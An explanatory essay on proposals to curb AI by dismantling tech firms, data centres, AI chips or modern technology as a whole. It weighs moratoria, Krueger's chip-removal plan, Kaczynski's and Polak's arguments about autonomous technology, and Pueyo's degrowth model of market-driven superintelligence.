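# Calls to dismantle large technology firms and advanced computing in order to stop AI: the arguments and their feasibility

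## What is being proposed, from breaking up firms to removing advanced computing

In April 2026 the AI researcher David Krueger called on governments to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. He wants to stop progress toward superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at virtually every intellectual task. He expects people to keep their phones and laptops. Some opponents of modern technology as a whole make related demands for other reasons, and so do some writers in the degrowth movement. That movement seeks a planned, democratic reduction of production and consumption in rich economies for ecological and social ends.

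Politicians and campaigners also ask for much milder measures, which get confused with dismantling. Splitting Google in two, refusing a permit for a new data centre and scrapping the chips in an old one would affect AI differently, in ways that depend on how companies make it. Only scrapping the chips is dismantling in the strict sense, which means deliberately and permanently taking existing firms, data centres, chips or chip factories out of use.

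### How an AI model comes about

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and instructions for doing arithmetic with them. Developers start with random numbers and feed in text, code or images. The computer predicts the next fragment of a text, compares its prediction with the actual one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. A full training run repeats this for trillions of fragments. Further training on worked problems and rated answers turns the text predictor into an assistant. After that the parameters stay fixed, and running the model means applying the arithmetic to whatever a user types in.

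All of this uses compute, the processing power needed to train and run models, which researchers measure in arithmetic operations or numbers of chips. An AI chip is a processor built to do many of these operations in parallel. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, part of If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a sense of scale. Nvidia's H100, one of the most common AI chips in mid-2025, cost around $30,000 and drew about as much power as an American home. Chips of this kind do AI work tens to thousands of times better than ordinary processors. Training a leading model took more than 100,000 of them for months, which is why they are housed together in data centres, large buildings with heavy-duty cooling and the power demand of a small city. Running a single copy of a finished model takes far less hardware than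 training it, although serving hundreds of millions of users takes a lot of hardware in total.

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most AI chips. Factories called fabs manufacture them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that five American firms, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone has about a quarter of the world's total. Chinese companies together have just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips and capacity they rent abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon.

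Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) roughly estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta) had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably runs smaller companies' models, open-weight models, tools for biology and robotics, and the recommender systems that choose what appears in social media feeds. Closing these developers would therefore leave many AI chips in use elsewhere, and removing the chips would take away much more than chatbots.

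Training a model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each fragment of text, so doubling both the parameters and the data quadruples the compute. For years, according to Epoch AI, larger models trained on more data were consistently more capable. Partly for that reason, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* that regulators should use training compute to identify the models that need scrutiny. The link between training compute and ability has since weakened, because developers now also gain a lot from synthetic data, from training one model on another's output and from extra training in reasoning, which simple counts of compute often miss. Compute also matters after training. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, shows that raising the limit on how much compute an AI agent may use on a task changes how hard a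 task it can solve.

Any plan that limits only hardware has a weak point in algorithmic efficiency, or how little compute it takes to reach a given level of ability. As researchers improve their methods, a fixed stock of chips can yield stronger models every year. Hardware is still the obvious target because data and methods can travel as files, while chips come from a handful of factories and end up in buildings that satellites can see. People worried about superintelligence and people worried about corporate power agree on little else, but both focus on compute. The AI Now Institute, a research group in the second camp, calls compute "profoundly monopolized at key points in the supply chain".

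### Six proposals, in order of how much they remove

A break-up splits a large firm into smaller competing ones, usually under competition law, while its activities continue. Senator Bernie Sanders told Axios (2025) that the government should break up OpenAI, and in the same interview he listed lost jobs and superintelligent AI among his worries. A break-up would leave every chip in place, and ChatGPT would keep running under new ownership. Most advocates of break-ups do not want AI to stop. In a speech her office published as *Warren Calls on Congress and Antitrust Enforcers to Take on Corporate Power* (2026), Elizabeth Warren asked Congress to mandate structural separation, which would keep one company from owning businesses whose interests conflict. She also defended antitrust law as a way to promote innovation. If she is right, a break-up would speed up AI, though the reorganisation might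 unintentionally slow it for a while.

Competition law can even hinder a slowdown. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A lawsuit described in AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) accuses four of them of already coordinating a slowdown at the expense of their paying subscribers. Breaking up firms would increase the number of parties to any such agreement.

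A moratorium temporarily bans new activity but leaves what exists in place. Sanders also sponsors one, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced in March. It would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws to provide for federal approval of AI products before release, share the economic gains, and protect electricity bills and the environment. The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June, described as a "temporary prohibition" in her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The stated purpose, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) from Bernie Sanders's office, is to slow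 AI down and "give democracy a chance to catch up".

It could also do little more than slow AI, because existing data centres would go on training and running models. It would prevent future growth in computing capacity, which is rapid. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But companies can train new models on a fixed stock of chips, as Epoch AI points out. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so even if the world stopped adding chips, the two could in principle expand their compute about fivefold by outbidding everyone else.

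Some proposals would ban the training of stronger models but leave existing data centers standing. Because nobody knows at what point AI becomes dangerous, Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop nearly all research that would make it more capable. Their draft measures in *If Anyone Builds It* would halt production of new AI chips, put existing ones under inspection and outlaw the publication of some research. Systems such as ChatGPT could keep running on monitored chips. AI would stay at roughly its present level if both the research ban and the hardware controls held. The campaign group PauseAI asks for something narrower. In Shaastra's *Pause before you leap* (2026), its head of strategy says the group is not completely against AI and wants to prevent highly capable general-purpose systems until people can control them safely.

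Krueger proposes removing AI chips and advanced fabs. Of the six proposals, this is the mildest that would dismantle anything. Phones, laptops and most websites would still work immediately afterwards, but the big chatbots would not, and neither would many of the recommender systems at companies like Meta, which run on the same kind of chip. Krueger says that consumers would mainly give up AI itself, which may be right if "AI" includes recommender systems as well as chatbots. AI would regress to what older, weaker hardware can support. Removing the fabs raises more problems than removing the chips, because some fabs also make advanced chips for phones. Closing those fabs would affect much more than AI within a few years, as phones wore out. Yudkowsky and Soares would let them keep operating and check what they produce.

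Dan McQuillan, a scholar of social computing at Goldsmiths in London, wants a withdrawal from large-scale computing, which he calls decomputing. *Resisting the Techno-Fascist Takeover* defines it as a combination of degrowth and a critical politics of technology, and *AI, Decomputing and the Interregnum* (2026) adds "deautomatisation". His proposal would remove more than Krueger's because he objects to scale. Krueger's plan would spare a warehouse of ordinary processors holding a government's merged databases, since it contains no AI chips, but McQuillan opposes that kind of centralised system. In a talk quoted in HOLO's *Dan McQuillan Considers the (Terrible) Ecology of AI* (2024), he argues for "computing within limits". Local councils of workers and residents would keep whatever small tools they judged worthwhile. Large-scale AI would be rolled back, though probably site by site.

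The most sweeping proposal comes from the activist group Anti-Tech Resistance, which wants to end the technological system, meaning all modern technology and the institutions that depend on it. The group regards these as one connected whole. AI would disappear along with the power grid, leaving something like small farming communities. Neo-Luddites, as some critics of modern technology call themselves, have held up such communities, including the Amish, as a model.

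### Three cases

The differences between these proposals are easiest to see in how each would treat particular objects, such as a hospital server used to find tumours in scans, a graphics card in a home gaming computer, or an open-weight model. An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters have been published, so anyone can copy and run it.

| Proposal | Hospital server | Graphics card | Open-weight model |
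|---|---|---|---|
| Break-up of large firms | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Moratorium on data centres | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Ban on training stronger models | Keeps running, perhaps with inspections | Unaffected for now | Existing copies stay, stronger successors never appear |
| Removal of AI chips and advanced fabs | Goes if it contains AI chips | Stays at first, hard to replace | Files survive, the largest have little to run on |
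| Withdrawal from large-scale computing | A local decision | Probably stays | Small ones may stay in use |
| End to the technological system | Goes | Goes | Goes with the machines |

The moratorium bill would almost certainly not cover the hospital's basement server. One of its tests for an AI data centre is a power capacity above 20 megawatts, combined with liquid cooling or racks that can take 20 kilowatts each. A server with eight H100-class chips draws around 10 kilowatts, one two-thousandth of the 20-megawatt limit. Another test has no numerical threshold and covers any site that develops or operates AI models "at scale", but a court would have to read that phrase very broadly to apply it to the hospital. Many hospitals, though, might rent their image analysis from a cloud company, and that service would have to compete for space in data centres that could no longer grow.

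The same server is a difficult case under Krueger's plan, where the chips it contains matter regardless of the good it does. A medical tool running on data-centre chips would lose them unless someone wrote an exemption, and every exemption leaves chips in circulation. McQuillan's approach depends less on the hardware than on whether the people affected want the tool, so a hospital's scanner software might well be kept and an insurer's claims-sorting system rejected.

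Graphics cards make it hard to define which chips to restrict, since gaming cards do the same sort of parallel arithmetic as AI chips, only less of it. The U.S. Senate's bill bases its export ban on use, covering semiconductors of every kind but only when they are headed for an AI data centre or for AI work at scale. If Anyone Builds It says the impact on consumer hardware would be minimal, which depends on leading models needing enormous numbers of specialised chips. Krueger concedes that governments might have to restrict more kinds of chips to capture enough compute, and that this gets harder as they include older generations. Gaming cards would be among the first chips added to a broader restriction.

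None of the six proposals could recall a published model, because copies sit on private drives in many countries and no one has a list of them. Break-ups and moratoria are not designed to. Taking away chips works indirectly, by leaving no hardware fast enough to run the largest models, but a small model can run on a gaming card or a laptop. A plan that lets ordinary users keep more of their hardware therefore also lets them keep running more published AI.

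### Desirable and feasible

Whether dismantling is desirable and whether it is feasible are separate questions, and people who argue about it often confuse them. On feasibility, Krueger points out that the supply chain for advanced chips lies mostly in the United States and allied countries, whose governments could shut it down if they wanted to. A critic can accept this and still object that medicine, finance and research depend on computing. Another reader might share all of Krueger's fears but doubt that the US and Chinese governments would ever agree. Advocates of dismantling also want different things from it. Someone afraid of superintelligence might accept a twenty-year halt to stronger AI if researchers could use the time to learn how to control it. A degrowth advocate would consider the same twenty years a failure if the old economy then returned.

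Breaking up firms is the mildest proposal, but two federal judges declined to break up Google after finding that it was an illegal monopolist, one in search and the other in advertising technology. In *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?* (Hendrix, 2026), Mihir Kshirsagar, who runs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, said that Google had argued its systems were nearly impossible to separate and that the government had not brought in the engineers to show otherwise. Barry Lynn of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, agreed that the government had argued this badly but also blamed the judges' lack of courage.

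Krueger and *If Anyone Builds It* both argue that removing or controlling compute gets harder with delay, because chips spread and better methods make it possible to do dangerous things with fewer of them. If so, a plan that would have worked in 2023 may already need to cover more countries and older hardware to have the same effect.

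## The argument that technology develops beyond human control

Anti-Tech Resistance activists want to end all modern technology because they believe nobody can control it. Removing AI chips would not satisfy them, since they think piecemeal reform cannot work. Their argument is older than computers. Some people accept several of its steps but reject its conclusion, so it matters which steps are sound.

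### From Butler's letter to Kaczynski's manifesto

*Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published in a Christchurch, New Zealand, newspaper in June 1863, applied Charles Darwin's theory of evolution to machinery. Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer who later became a novelist, wrote it under the name "Cellarius" less than four years after Darwin published his theory. He treated the lever as the common ancestor of all machines and the pocket watch as a descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. In his account, people keep and improve the machines that serve them, and this drives the evolution of machines as natural selection drives that of animals. Butler expected machines to eventually become the superior race and look after humans much as humans look after horses and dogs. More people every day were already spending their working lives tending and improving machines,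 so he thought machines would not have to seize power. He proposed destroying every machine at once, and argued that if this was impossible, it proved that human enslavement had already begun.

It is hard to tell how seriously he meant this, since the letter also contains jokes about steam engines courting. He returned to the idea in Erewhon (1872), a satirical novel about a country whose people destroyed their machines after a professor persuaded them that machines would supplant humanity. They argue for years over whether to spare a kind of mangle used by washerwomen. They finally scrap everything invented in the previous 271 years, a cutoff that just includes the mangle, and civil wars follow. Anyone deciding which graphics cards count as AI chips has a similar problem of where to draw the line.

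The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave the idea its modern form in *The Technological Society* (1954). He wrote about "technique", by which he meant every method rationally developed for efficiency, in offices, advertising and police work as well as in factories. He argued that technique is autonomous. Once one method is clearly the most efficient, people no longer really choose it, because anyone who prefers a slower one loses out. He also argued that techniques depend on each other so closely that people cannot keep the good uses and drop the bad. Ellul still thought resistance was possible, and wrote in a foreword to the American edition that the course of events could change if enough people saw the danger and asserted their freedom. Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) is a scholarly book on the idea and its history.

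Ted Kaczynski, an American mathematician who died in 2023, read Ellul and drew a far more drastic conclusion. Between 1978 and 1995 he murdered a computer shop owner, an advertising executive and a timber lobbyist with bombs, and injured 23 other people. In 1995 he threatened to kill again unless a newspaper printed his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995), signed "FC". The Washington Post published it on the advice of the Attorney General and the director of the FBI. His family recognised the style, and the FBI arrested him the following year. In prison he wrote *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016), which sets out his argument at greater length.

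Kaczynski's lawyers attributed his beliefs to mental illness. The political theorist Sean Fleming, in *Searching for Ecoterrorism* (2024), examined the journals and drafts that the FBI took from Kaczynski's cabin and found little evidence of delusions. He judged the belief system no more delusional than other radical ideologies. Rejecting Kaczynski's ideas therefore requires an argument against them rather than a diagnosis. Fleming also argues that Kaczynski was not really an environmentalist, because he opposed technology chiefly for what he thought it did to human freedom.

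### The argument in six steps

Kaczynski and those who think like him do not set the argument out as a list, but it comes to this:

1. A new technology gives an advantage to those who adopt it early.
2. Their rivals then have to adopt it too, even if everyone would have been better off without it.
3. Society rearranges itself around the technology, which turns from optional to required.
4. Nobody can keep the useful technologies and discard the harmful ones, because they depend on each other.
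5. No society can steer technological development as a whole.
6. Reform therefore fails, and the only way to stop the harm is to end the technological system.

The early steps describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by making a choice that leaves all of them worse off if they all make it. For example, two rival news sites might each be deciding whether to let AI write their articles. The numbers below are invented profits, with site A's listed first, and only their ranking matters.

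| | B holds back | B adopts AI |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A adopts AI** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A earns 4 by adopting and 3 by holding back. If B adopts, A earns 2 by adopting and 1 by holding back. A therefore adopts in either case. B reasons the same way, so both adopt and earn 2 each, perhaps because readers no longer trust either of them. If both had held back, each would have earned 3.

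After that, holding back becomes a worse option. Kaczynski's example is the car. At first nobody had to own one, and people who walked lost nothing. Then cities spread out until most people no longer lived within walking distance of work and shops, and anyone without a car depended on public transport. In the table, the 1 that a site earns by holding back alone would fall towards zero.

Kaczynski gave two reasons why a society could not decide to stop this. The first is that nobody can predict how a whole society will develop, and people cannot control what they cannot predict. The second is competition. In *Why the Technological System Will Destroy Itself* (2011), he defined a self-propagating system as one that tends to promote its own survival and propagation, and he counted nations and companies as well as animals. He argued that a group that gives up some power today to avoid damage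 in fifty years tends to lose to a group that does not. Leaders who see the damage coming are therefore replaced by less scrupulous rivals before they can prevent it. Kaczynski expected this competition to end in the destruction of the biosphere.

### A technological organism with AI as its brain

Jason Polak applies the argument to present-day AI in *Technology is becoming a cohesive organism*, a chapter of a book on his website that he updated in November 2025. He thinks all technology and the humans who run it now amount to a living thing, the "technological organism". He argues that a sufficiently complex mass of machines and people acquires purposes that none of its members chose, much as an ant colony behaves in ways no one could predict by studying a single ant.

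Polak divides the organism's life into three stages. In the first, before fossil fuels and modern communications, inventions came more or less at random, most of them helped people, and a small society could decline them. In the second, transport and telecommunications gave the organism a nervous system. New products benefited ordinary people less and less, as in the move from 3G to 4G to 5G phone networks, while the damage to nature grew. In the third, which he thinks is just beginning, AI is giving the organism a brain, and technology advances only for its own sake and has less need of human workers. He says there might be a fourth stage in which it discards people completely.

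Polak warns against blaming capitalism for everything. He describes it as the environment in which the organism thrives. Competition for profit creates more prisoner's dilemmas, and technology in return supplies global markets with communications and governments with the means to put down revolts. In his view, replacing capitalism would leave the organism alive. The Soviet Union gives this some support, since it built nuclear weapons and computers without private shareholders, largely to keep up with a rival. But Polak also writes that without global capitalism most people would have very little incentive to develop technology further. If so, ending capitalism would come close to stopping the organism, and the people he criticises would be nearly right.

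Consumerism explains how ordinary people keep the process going. Polak thinks people have become addicted to announcements of new phones and entertainment. They also have little choice but to buy new phones once telecommunications companies have agreed to replace the networks their old ones use. Polak refuses to use generative AI but expects others to take it up regardless. In some places he wants to kill the organism outright, while in others he hopes for a movement that destroys its "higher functions" so that people can take charge of the technology that remains. Such a movement would presumably destroy AI first.

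### Anti-Tech Resistance

Admirers of Kaczynski's books founded Anti-Tech Resistance in France in 2022, and it has since renamed itself Anti-Tech Revolution. It wants people to return to pre-industrial tools. Its members call it an above-ground movement, and its known activism has been lawful. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes its means as legal and non-violent and distinguishes it from violent extremists.

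Anti-Tech Resistance's activities so far are modest. Low-tech Lab's *Anti-Tech Resistance*, an entry in a French directory of low-tech projects, mentions courses in the criticism of technology, talks, café debates, film discussions and training in low-tech and farming skills. The group also disrupts events. In its press release *European Cyber Week* (2024), it took credit for the cancellation of a talk at a security conference in Rennes, where military and industrial speakers were promoting AI. In February 2025 it held a counter-summit against an international AI summit in Paris, then disrupted a rival counter-summit whose organisers had invited the city's mayor. Left-wing and environmental groups in France have called the group reactionary.

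The group hopes for a revolution that would make industrial technology fail, with each breakdown causing the next. Debates and courses seem unlikely to bring that about, but they might prepare people to act in a crisis that had other causes. Kaczynski imagined roughly this role for a revolutionary movement, though he did not restrict it to legal means.

### When rivals have to follow

The claim about competition is the strongest part of the argument. In *The Unabomber's Ethics* (2019), the philosopher Ole Martin Moen rejects Kaczynski's conclusion but agrees that technological progress is an arms race, in which a group that abstains gives the others an advantage. He adds that defenders of advanced technology, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, share this worry about AI.

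But the dilemma exists only if both sites earn less when both adopt than when neither does. If both earned 5 when both adopted, each would still follow the other, and both would be better off. Telephones and vaccines work roughly like this, because they become more useful to everyone as more people take them up. Polak accepts that not every choice about technology is a prisoner's dilemma. He wants people to judge a technology by comparing life before anyone had it with life after nearly everyone does. That is the right comparison, but it requires evidence about each technology, and his examples of faster networks and sharper video don't represent all of them.

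Whether the table fits AI depends on the harm AI would do. It would fit if AI merely made every company's work a little worse. But if the first superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it, building it first would bring no advantage, and a company convinced of this would have no reason to race. Companies can still race if they disagree about the danger, or if each thinks it is more careful than its competitors. Part of the remedy is then to change minds, which would not help two news sites that both already understood the table.

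Outsiders can also change the payoffs. A fine of 2 for using AI would cut the reward for adopting alone from 4 to 2, less than the 3 a site earns when both hold back. If its rival adopted, a site would earn nothing by adopting too and 1 by holding back, so both sites would abstain. They might also abstain without a fine if they expected to compete for years and could see what the other was doing. Each could promise to hold back only as long as the other did. A site that cheated would gain 1 in the first year and lose 1 in every year after it, so the promise would hold if both valued each year's profit at least half as much as the previous year's.

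Defenders of Kaczynski's argument can reasonably reply that a country that fines its own companies may fall behind one that does not. The same table then applies to governments instead of news sites, and there is no world government to impose the fine. This is a real concern about international enforcement, but it does not show that restraint is impossible.

### The Amish and selective refusal

The Amish, a Christian group living mainly in the United States and Canada, are the usual counterexample to the claim that technology turns from optional to required. Local congregations decide which devices their members may use, largely by judging each one's probable effect on the community. Most forbid members to own cars but let them ride in other people's. Many reject the public electricity grid but accept batteries or compressed air, and some put a shared telephone in a hut at the end of the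 lane, where it cannot interrupt family life. The Amish population has grown to around 400,000 because families are large and most children choose to join the church.

Polak, by contrast, writes that technology is slowly encroaching on the Amish and that they have made compromises they did not want. That is partly true, but an unwelcome compromise is still a decision, and their telephone huts show that they have some control over technology. The better objection is that they depend on the society around them. They use public roads and modern hospitals, sell to customers who drive cars, and have needed legal exemptions, for instance to end schooling after the eighth grade. Their example shows that a community with strong shared rules can refuse particular technologies for generations. It gives much less reason to think that a whole country could do so while competing with others, and Amish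 restraint has not slowed AI.

### Keeping the useful parts

Kaczynski's main example of inseparable technologies is medicine. Advanced treatment depends on chemistry, physics, computer science and expensive equipment, which only a rich industrial society can supply, so a society that wants the treatment has to accept the rest. In *Industrial Society and Its Future* he did separate small-scale technology, which a village can maintain without outside help, from technology that depends on large organisations. The refrigerator is in the second group because it needs factory-made parts and reliable electricity.

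This does show that technologies depend on one another, but the dependence often runs in one direction. Power grids, which AI chips need, worked for a century without them. Hospitals had scanners and antibiotics long before large language models existed. Removing the newest technology does not automatically mean losing the older ones. Even with the refrigerator, the bad can be separated from the good. From the late 1980s governments phased out the chemicals in it that were destroying the ozone layer, and people kept their refrigerators.

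Other opponents of industrial society also accept some technologies and reject others. In an interview with the French magazine Terrestres (2025), a group of anti-industrial writers proposed judging a tool by whether people can understand how it works and whether they can collectively look after it, from manufacture to disposal, on a reasonable scale. Nuclear power fails badly by these criteria, but a blacksmith's tool passes, and so might a small electronic device that takes a few days' training to understand. In *The Unabomber and the Future of Industrial Society* (1996), T. Fulano shared much of Kaczynski's hostility to industrial society but preferred withdrawing from it carefully to destroying it. That approach only makes sense if people can give up some parts of industrial society before others.

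A defender of Kaczynski could answer that dependence grows with time. Hospitals managed without AI in 2015, but by 2035 they may have dismissed the staff who knew how to work without it. This seems right and weakens the case for waiting, but it does not make separation impossible today. A more serious difficulty for anyone who wants to remove only the chips is that a society that kept its factories and universities might develop AI again.

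David Krueger's plan to scrap AI chips while people keep their laptops depends on whether the parts of modern technology can be separated. If they can't, the plan would either fail or destroy far more than he intends. Kaczynski would lose his reason for insisting on getting rid of all modern technology if governments could remove AI chips and leave the rest working.

### Who does the steering

Moen also agrees with Kaczynski that nobody can foresee the larger effects of a technology. No one knew that the printing press would help set off the Reformation. Yet people can control many things without predicting them far ahead. A sailor who cannot forecast the next gust can still reach port by correcting course when the wind changes. Controlling a technology this way requires people to notice bad results in time and be able to undo them. Kaczynski's argument is therefore strongest for technologies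 whose damage is sudden or permanent. Those who fear superintelligence believe it is one of these, and they reach that view without a general theory of technology.

Historians and sociologists of technology also object that developments that seem to follow from the logic of technology often result from people's decisions. In a 1985 essay, the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan examined why American refrigerators hum by comparing two competing designs. Electric models used a motor-driven compressor, while gas models had no motor, ran silently and worked well. Cowan concluded that the electric design won mainly because General Electric and a few other very large companies put their money and marketing behind it, while the makers of gas refrigerators were small. With different investors, the gas design could have won. Polak's example of phone networks can be read the same way, since by his own account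 they changed because telecommunications companies agreed to change them.

A believer in autonomous technology can accept Cowan's history and keep most of that belief. The companies were choosing between two kinds of refrigerator, and nobody could choose to have none. People may shape the details of a technology and still be unable to stop the general direction. Polak, who dismisses much of this scholarship as the work of "fanatical social constructivists", asks the sharper question of how far a society could stop or remove a technology once most people understood that it was harmful. Answering that would require counting successes and failures. He offers the slow response to climate change and some conversations with people who think progress is unstoppable, which is thin evidence for a claim about all technology.

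He also concedes that technology is not fully deterministic and that a strong and wise society can resist its growth. He therefore needs a reason to think today's societies cannot become strong enough to do so, but he has mostly described how difficult it would be.

### The organism as a metaphor

Polak insists that the technological organism is literally an organism. He writes that it wants to grow, and that it isolates people from nature and from each other because it realises that some of them may threaten it. The isolation has simpler explanations, such as streaming companies making money when people stay indoors, whether or not a larger being benefits. His account of competitive adoption does not depend on the organism, so the observations that support that account are not also evidence for the organism.

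The metaphor adds a prediction that technology as a whole will defend itself, but the comparison with biology does not support this. Ant colonies defend themselves because colonies that failed to do so left fewer descendants. There is only one worldwide technological system, and it has no competitors or offspring, so natural selection cannot have acted on it. Kaczynski's version is more careful on this point, since companies and nations compete and some disappear. He predicts that particular groups will defend their own interests, sometimes against one another, so it may be possible to play them off against each other.

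Polak does not use the organism comparison to predict anything that the ordinary motives of companies and governments do not already explain. If the comparison did help with such predictions, Polak could fairly defend it as useful at a high level without being literally true at a lower one. Economists, for example, say that a market "expects" a rise in interest rates, and the phrase can help them predict prices. Butler, who came up with the comparison, may have been joking.

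### Dismantling what nobody controls

Even if technology were beyond human control, the case for ending it would also depend on judging that life afterwards would be better, or at least less bad. Moen thinks Kaczynski reached that judgement by weighing harms unevenly. Kaczynski wrote that people in pre-industrial societies could accept disease stoically because it was nobody's fault, but he did not think modern people could be stoic about bureaucracy. Polak takes a similar view of disease when he argues that a world without modern science would have lived through COVID-19 much as before, with many deaths but no great disruption. Kaczynski also claimed that continued progress could only leave humans extinct or living like domestic animals. Moen points out that Kaczynski gave no argument for this, and that it is a strange forecast from someone who believed no society can predict its own future.

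A more basic difficulty, already present in Butler's letter, is that if humans cannot control technology, they can hardly dismantle it on purpose. Moen notes that every country would have to shut down its machines at about the same time, because by Kaczynski's own reasoning any country that kept them would gain an advantage over the rest. A movement that could coordinate this would have the kind of control that Kaczynski said was impossible. It could presumably use the same powers to ban only a few dangerous technologies while preserving hospitals.

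The best reply is that breaking something takes less control than steering it, just as a person who cannot drive can still wreck a car. Kaczynski similarly argued that reformers have to hold technology back forever and on many fronts, while revolutionaries have to win only once, when a crisis has already weakened the system. He also thought a simple, drastic goal would attract more committed followers than a complicated reform.

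A collapse of industrial society might not need much planning, but it would also have to last. The first group of survivors to get a factory working again would have an advantage over its neighbours, who would have to follow. Kaczynski thought that rebuilding would be very slow, because people would need tools to make the tools to make a refrigerator, and he may have been right. He admitted in the manifesto that industrial society might return, perhaps in 500 or 1,000 years, and left the problem to the people alive then.

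## The argument that economic growth and consumption produce AI

Degrowth writers mostly blame the economy for harmful AI, whereas Kaczynski blamed technology itself. They think companies build AI the way they do because they have to keep growing, and that an economy organized around other aims would produce different AI, or much less of it. If they are right, people could escape the harm without returning to pre-industrial tools, but they would have to change what companies compete for, which may not be any easier.

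Salvador Pueyo, an ecologist at the University of Barcelona, has worked out this argument in the most detail. Other writers on superintelligence mostly saw a technical problem, in which the goals programmers manage to give a machine determine whether it is friendly or hostile. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, supposed that the programmers had succeeded and asked what would happen if superintelligent machines then did exactly what markets reward.

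### Superintelligence that serves markets

In Pueyo's thought experiment, governments see their main job as creating and supporting markets and otherwise don't interfere, a policy he calls neoliberal. Technology is so advanced that technical limits hardly matter. Firms let machines make their decisions, and nobody programs the machines to hurt anyone.

Pueyo relies on several schools of economics that expect firms in capitalist markets to maximise their growth. Managers may want growth for its own sake, but the argument works without that. Firms that grow faster come to make up more of the economy whatever anyone intended, much as better-adapted animals leave more descendants. Growth depends largely on retained earnings, the money a firm keeps after paying everybody else. For all firms together, Pueyo writes:

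RE = F(R, L, K) − w·L − (i + δ)·K − g

| Symbol | Meaning | What competition does to it |
|---|---|---|
| RE | Earnings that firms retain in a given period | Rises |
| F | Output, which depends on R, L and K and also on E, the state of the environment | Rises for any given inputs, unless damage to E holds it back |
| R | Natural resources | Firms use them more efficiently but probably use more in total |
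| L | Human labour | Falls to zero, or survives where people cost less than machines |
| K | Capital, including intelligent machines | Takes over management and other skilled work |
| w | Wages | Fall to what people need to survive and work, or to zero |
| i | Dividends and interest paid to households, per unit of capital | Falls to zero |
| δ | Depreciation, the rate at which capital loses value | Falls, except where rivalry forces early replacement |
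| g | Taxes minus what firms get back from government | Settles at whatever governments and firms negotiate |

Most of these symbols stand for lists of numbers, since there are many kinds of labour and resources. For example, w·L is the amount of each kind of labour multiplied by its wage, added up over all kinds.

The same calculation applies to a single firm. Suppose a firm has capital worth 200 and produces 100 a year. It pays 60 in wages, 15 to its owners and 10 in tax, and spends 10 on replacing worn-out equipment. That leaves 5 to invest, so it grows by 2.5% a year. A rival with the same costs but no owners to pay can invest 20 and grows by 10% a year. After twenty years the rival is about four times as large. A third firm that also halved its wage bill would grow faster than either.

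Wages fall in the thought experiment partly because of advertising. AI already chooses which advertisements people see, and Pueyo expects it to get much better at making them want things. People then work longer hours to afford more, and the extra labour pushes pay down. He cites research that links advertising to longer hours and lower wages. Firms also teach workers to identify with the company, which lowers labour costs further. In the extreme case, people are addicted to both shopping and work and earn just enough to keep going. They might keep their jobs because human bodies consist of common elements that nature recycles, while machines need scarce metals.

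People this poor cannot buy much. Firms would sell mostly to other firms, which would buy equipment to grow. Production would no longer serve any human purpose, but it would still damage the environment. Pueyo expects machines to use resources extremely efficiently, but when something becomes cheaper to use, people and firms often use more of it (the rebound effect). Even with unlimited fusion power, waste heat would eventually warm the planet.

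The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that in an astronomically rich economy even a tiny share of the wealth would be a fortune. Pueyo replies that this depends on what is scarce. If online services grew but farmland did not, firms would bid up the price of land and energy, and a tiny share might not buy enough food.

### Whether the owners would lose too

Pueyo expects managers and shareholders to lose their roles too. Machines would take over the work of senior managers. Shareholders have a function as long as they decide where money goes, but by the mid-2010s automated systems already accounted for half to two thirds of US share trading. Firms owned by other firms, or by nobody, would outgrow those that paid households. This gives him hope, because it gives the richest people a selfish reason to join everyone else in changing the economy.

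It is also the least convincing part of the model. When a company reinvests its earnings, its shares usually rise, and its owners can sell some. Amazon has never paid a dividend, yet it made its founder one of the richest people in the world. Growing companies also need money from investors, who expect a return. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and added a for-profit arm four years later because donations could not pay for the compute it wanted. So far, promising money to owners has helped AI companies grow. Pueyo could answer that automated firms might one day finance each other and stop needing human savings. But shareholders would first have to lose legal control of their property, even though governments in that world exist mainly to protect markets.

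His account of consumption fits the present better. Google and Meta, which own much of the world's AI compute, earn most of their revenue from advertising, so shoppers who never use a chatbot still pay for a good deal of AI hardware.

Pueyo uses his equation to work out which way each term would move if governments did almost nothing, but he does not solve it or fit it to data. Real governments do far more than he assumes. He accepts that the uncertainty is vast and claims only that the scenario is likely enough to worry about.

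### Three obstacles to reform, and a remedy

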